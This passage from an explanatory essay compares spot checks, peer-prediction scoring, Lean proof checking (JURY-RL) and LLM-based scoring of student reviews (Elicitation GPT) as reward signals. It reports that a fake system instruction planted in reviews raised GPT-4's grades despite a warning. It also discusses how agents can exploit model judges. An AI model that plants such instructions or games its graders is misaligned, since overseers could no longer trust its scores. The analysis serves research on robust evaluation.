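Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They point out that fixing the reward makes the number of checks arbitrary. In the running example, the payer could check 0.5% of proofs and pay a bonus of 5,000, with the same average payout and incentive. This holds if reviewers care only about their average payout, but real payers can't offer unlimited bonuses, and a reviewer may not trust a reward that arrives once in hundreds of proofs.

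They also object that the theorem assumes its conclusion. It applies only to mechanisms under which reporting the cue earns at least as high a reward as honesty when work takes no effort, and by that standard such mechanisms are worth no checks. They accept that the theorem could still be a strong criticism, because cues that are easy to judge are common. People who label chatbot answers, for instance, can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true.

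Their own measure is the share of cases a payer would have to check to motivate agents as well as a given peer mechanism does. A *spot-check equivalence* of 0.2 means that the mechanism motivates agents as well as comparing 20% of reports with the truth would. They rank agents by score and pay by rank, so the strength of the incentive depends on how far extra effort moves an agent's score relative to the noise in it. The payer can estimate this without knowing any true answers, by randomly corrupting some of an agent's reports and seeing how far the score falls.

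In simulations, 50 agents each labelled 50 of 500 tasks, with error rates taken from a real crowdsourcing dataset. At moderate effort, the scores based on mutual information did slightly worse than checking half the tasks against the truth, and plain output agreement did better than checking 60%. When everyone made little effort, all the peer mechanisms were equivalent to checking far fewer tasks, because careless peers' labels are a noisy standard. Kong's determinant payment did badly because it is so noisy.

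These figures leave out the problem that Gao and colleagues raise. The simulated agents always reported what they saw, and their low-effort labels were independent noise rather than responses to a common cue, which is how plain output agreement could do so well. The figures are useful to a payer who worries about agents being lazy but not about them coordinating.

A payer can also arrange the reviewers so that checking a few of them gives many a reason to report honestly. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and co-authors that places students in a tree. The payer checks students at the top against the truth and scores everyone else against someone in the layer above. The top layer has reason to be honest, so each layer below does too, which makes honesty the only equilibrium. This avoids the theorem because students know which layer they are in, so the payer no longer treats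 everyone alike.

### A formal proof as the check

When a language model solves maths problems, a computer-checked proof can replace the expert. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model attempts each problem eight times, and its most common answer becomes the candidate. Other models translate the problem and candidate answer into Lean, a formal language for mathematics, check that the translation is faithful and search for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, attempts that gave the candidate answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

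If no proof is found, the answer may be wrong or the search may have failed. JURY-RL then slightly penalises the leading answer and rewards the more popular of the remaining answers. If four attempts give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third, the reward is almost zero for each of the four, about 0.09 for each of the three and about -0.25 for the last one.

The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general skills, after training on 7,500 maths problems.

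| reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct labels | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| verdict of a language-model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| proof check, zero reward if no proof | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| proof check, majority vote if no proof | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL roughly matched training on correct labels, though the paper gives conflicting figures for which did better at mathematics on the 7B model.

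The two rows above JURY-RL come close to the comparison Gao and colleagues made in theory. Giving every attempt zero reward works like a flat fee, and the majority vote adds a reward for agreement. Adding that reward made all three models worse, though only negligibly for Llama. Both Qwen models ended up solving none of the problems from two years of AIME, a school mathematics competition.

The cause is different here because the unproved cases aren't a random sample. At the start of training on Qwen2.5-7B, Lean accepted the leading answer on 53.0% of problems. According to Chen and colleagues, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct, and Lean accepted 88.0% of the correct leading answers. These figures imply that the leading answer was right on only about 13% of the problems without a proof, so rewarding agreement on those problems mostly reinforces mistakes.

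JURY-RL's fallback usually can't find the right answer either, because in about 80% of cases where the leading answer was wrong, none of the eight attempts was correct. The fallback's advantage of 0.7 to 1.9 points over zero reward therefore probably comes from keeping the model's answers varied, which Chen and colleagues also observed.

Lean's proof checker is extremely reliable, but 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong, mainly because a language model had mistranslated the problem. A language-model judge was wrong about 24.1% of the answers it accepted. The Lean check is also hard to manipulate, because the translating model sees only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. Formalising a whole written proof would give its author much more text to exploit.

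### Narrow questions about a text

When the trusted report is a text, such as an instructor's review, the payer can score the agent's text against it point by point, as in the earlier homework example. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, prove that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect to score higher than they would by answering "I don't know", even if the model makes mistakes and the student's text exploits them. Manipulation can change the answers the model records, but they are still chosen without knowledge of this homework, and a proper scoring rule gives no such answers a higher expected score than the prior.

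According to Lu and colleagues, honesty remains optimal for students who have read the homework if the model has at most a 50% chance of misreading what a text says about a point. In the earlier example of a point that holds in 20% of homeworks, a student who knows it doesn't hold earns 0.625 if the model records that and 0.375 if it records the opposite. An honest text therefore earns at least 0.5 on average and a false one at most 0.5. The condition has to hold for every text a student might write, but an error rate just under 50% is much easier to achieve than the tiny errors that information scores can tolerate. The result also assumes that the model reads the instructor's review perfectly.

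Asking a model for an overall verdict offers no such protection, even when the model has the instructor's review. Wu and Hartline added a fake system instruction to student reviews, asking for a slightly higher score. This raised GPT-4's verdicts by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the prompt included a warning about such tricks.

In two undergraduate classes, student rankings based on the direct verdicts were closer to the instructor's (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.73) than those based on Wu and Hartline's most consistent rule (0.65 in both). But in all three classes they studied, the rule's scores followed students' overall course grades more closely, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.65, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 for the direct verdicts. The classes had only 12 to 24 students, so these differences could easily be chance. The rule scores only the two topics with the most points,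 which tends to exclude easy observations about length or typos.

Whoever sets the reward can decide how much each point matters in a proper scoring rule. Lu and colleagues use this freedom to fit a rule to the instructor's own scores while keeping honesty optimal. The fitted rule's correlation with those scores was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for a plain average over all points. Each assignment had only about 23 student reviews, and the rule has six adjustable numbers for each point, so some of this agreement may not carry over to new reviews.

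### Where no check exists

Lean can check whether an answer to a well-defined problem is right, but not whether a research proposal is promising or an essay is insightful. Gao and colleagues say that trusted reports can practically always be obtained with some effort or expense. This claim is reasonable for homework, but less so for work that experts can't reliably judge.

The researchers in *TASTE* agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs before discussion. If each researcher's preference were an independent, noisy reading of the truth, each would be right about 62% of the time. Using such an expert for the spot checks would raise the bonus in the running example from 500 to about 2,000. If the experts instead share a blind spot, a larger bonus makes matters worse, because a reviewer who reports a gap that the experts all miss loses the bonus.

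Spot checks protect the unchecked cases only if agents can't tell which cases the payer might check. If the payer can verify routine proofs but not novel ones, a reviewer who recognises a novel proof has no reason to read it. A flat fee on unchecked cases gives a model in training no signal, so the payer relies on the model carrying over habits it learned from the checked cases. The hardest cases are usually the easiest to recognise as uncheckable and the least like the ones the model trained on.
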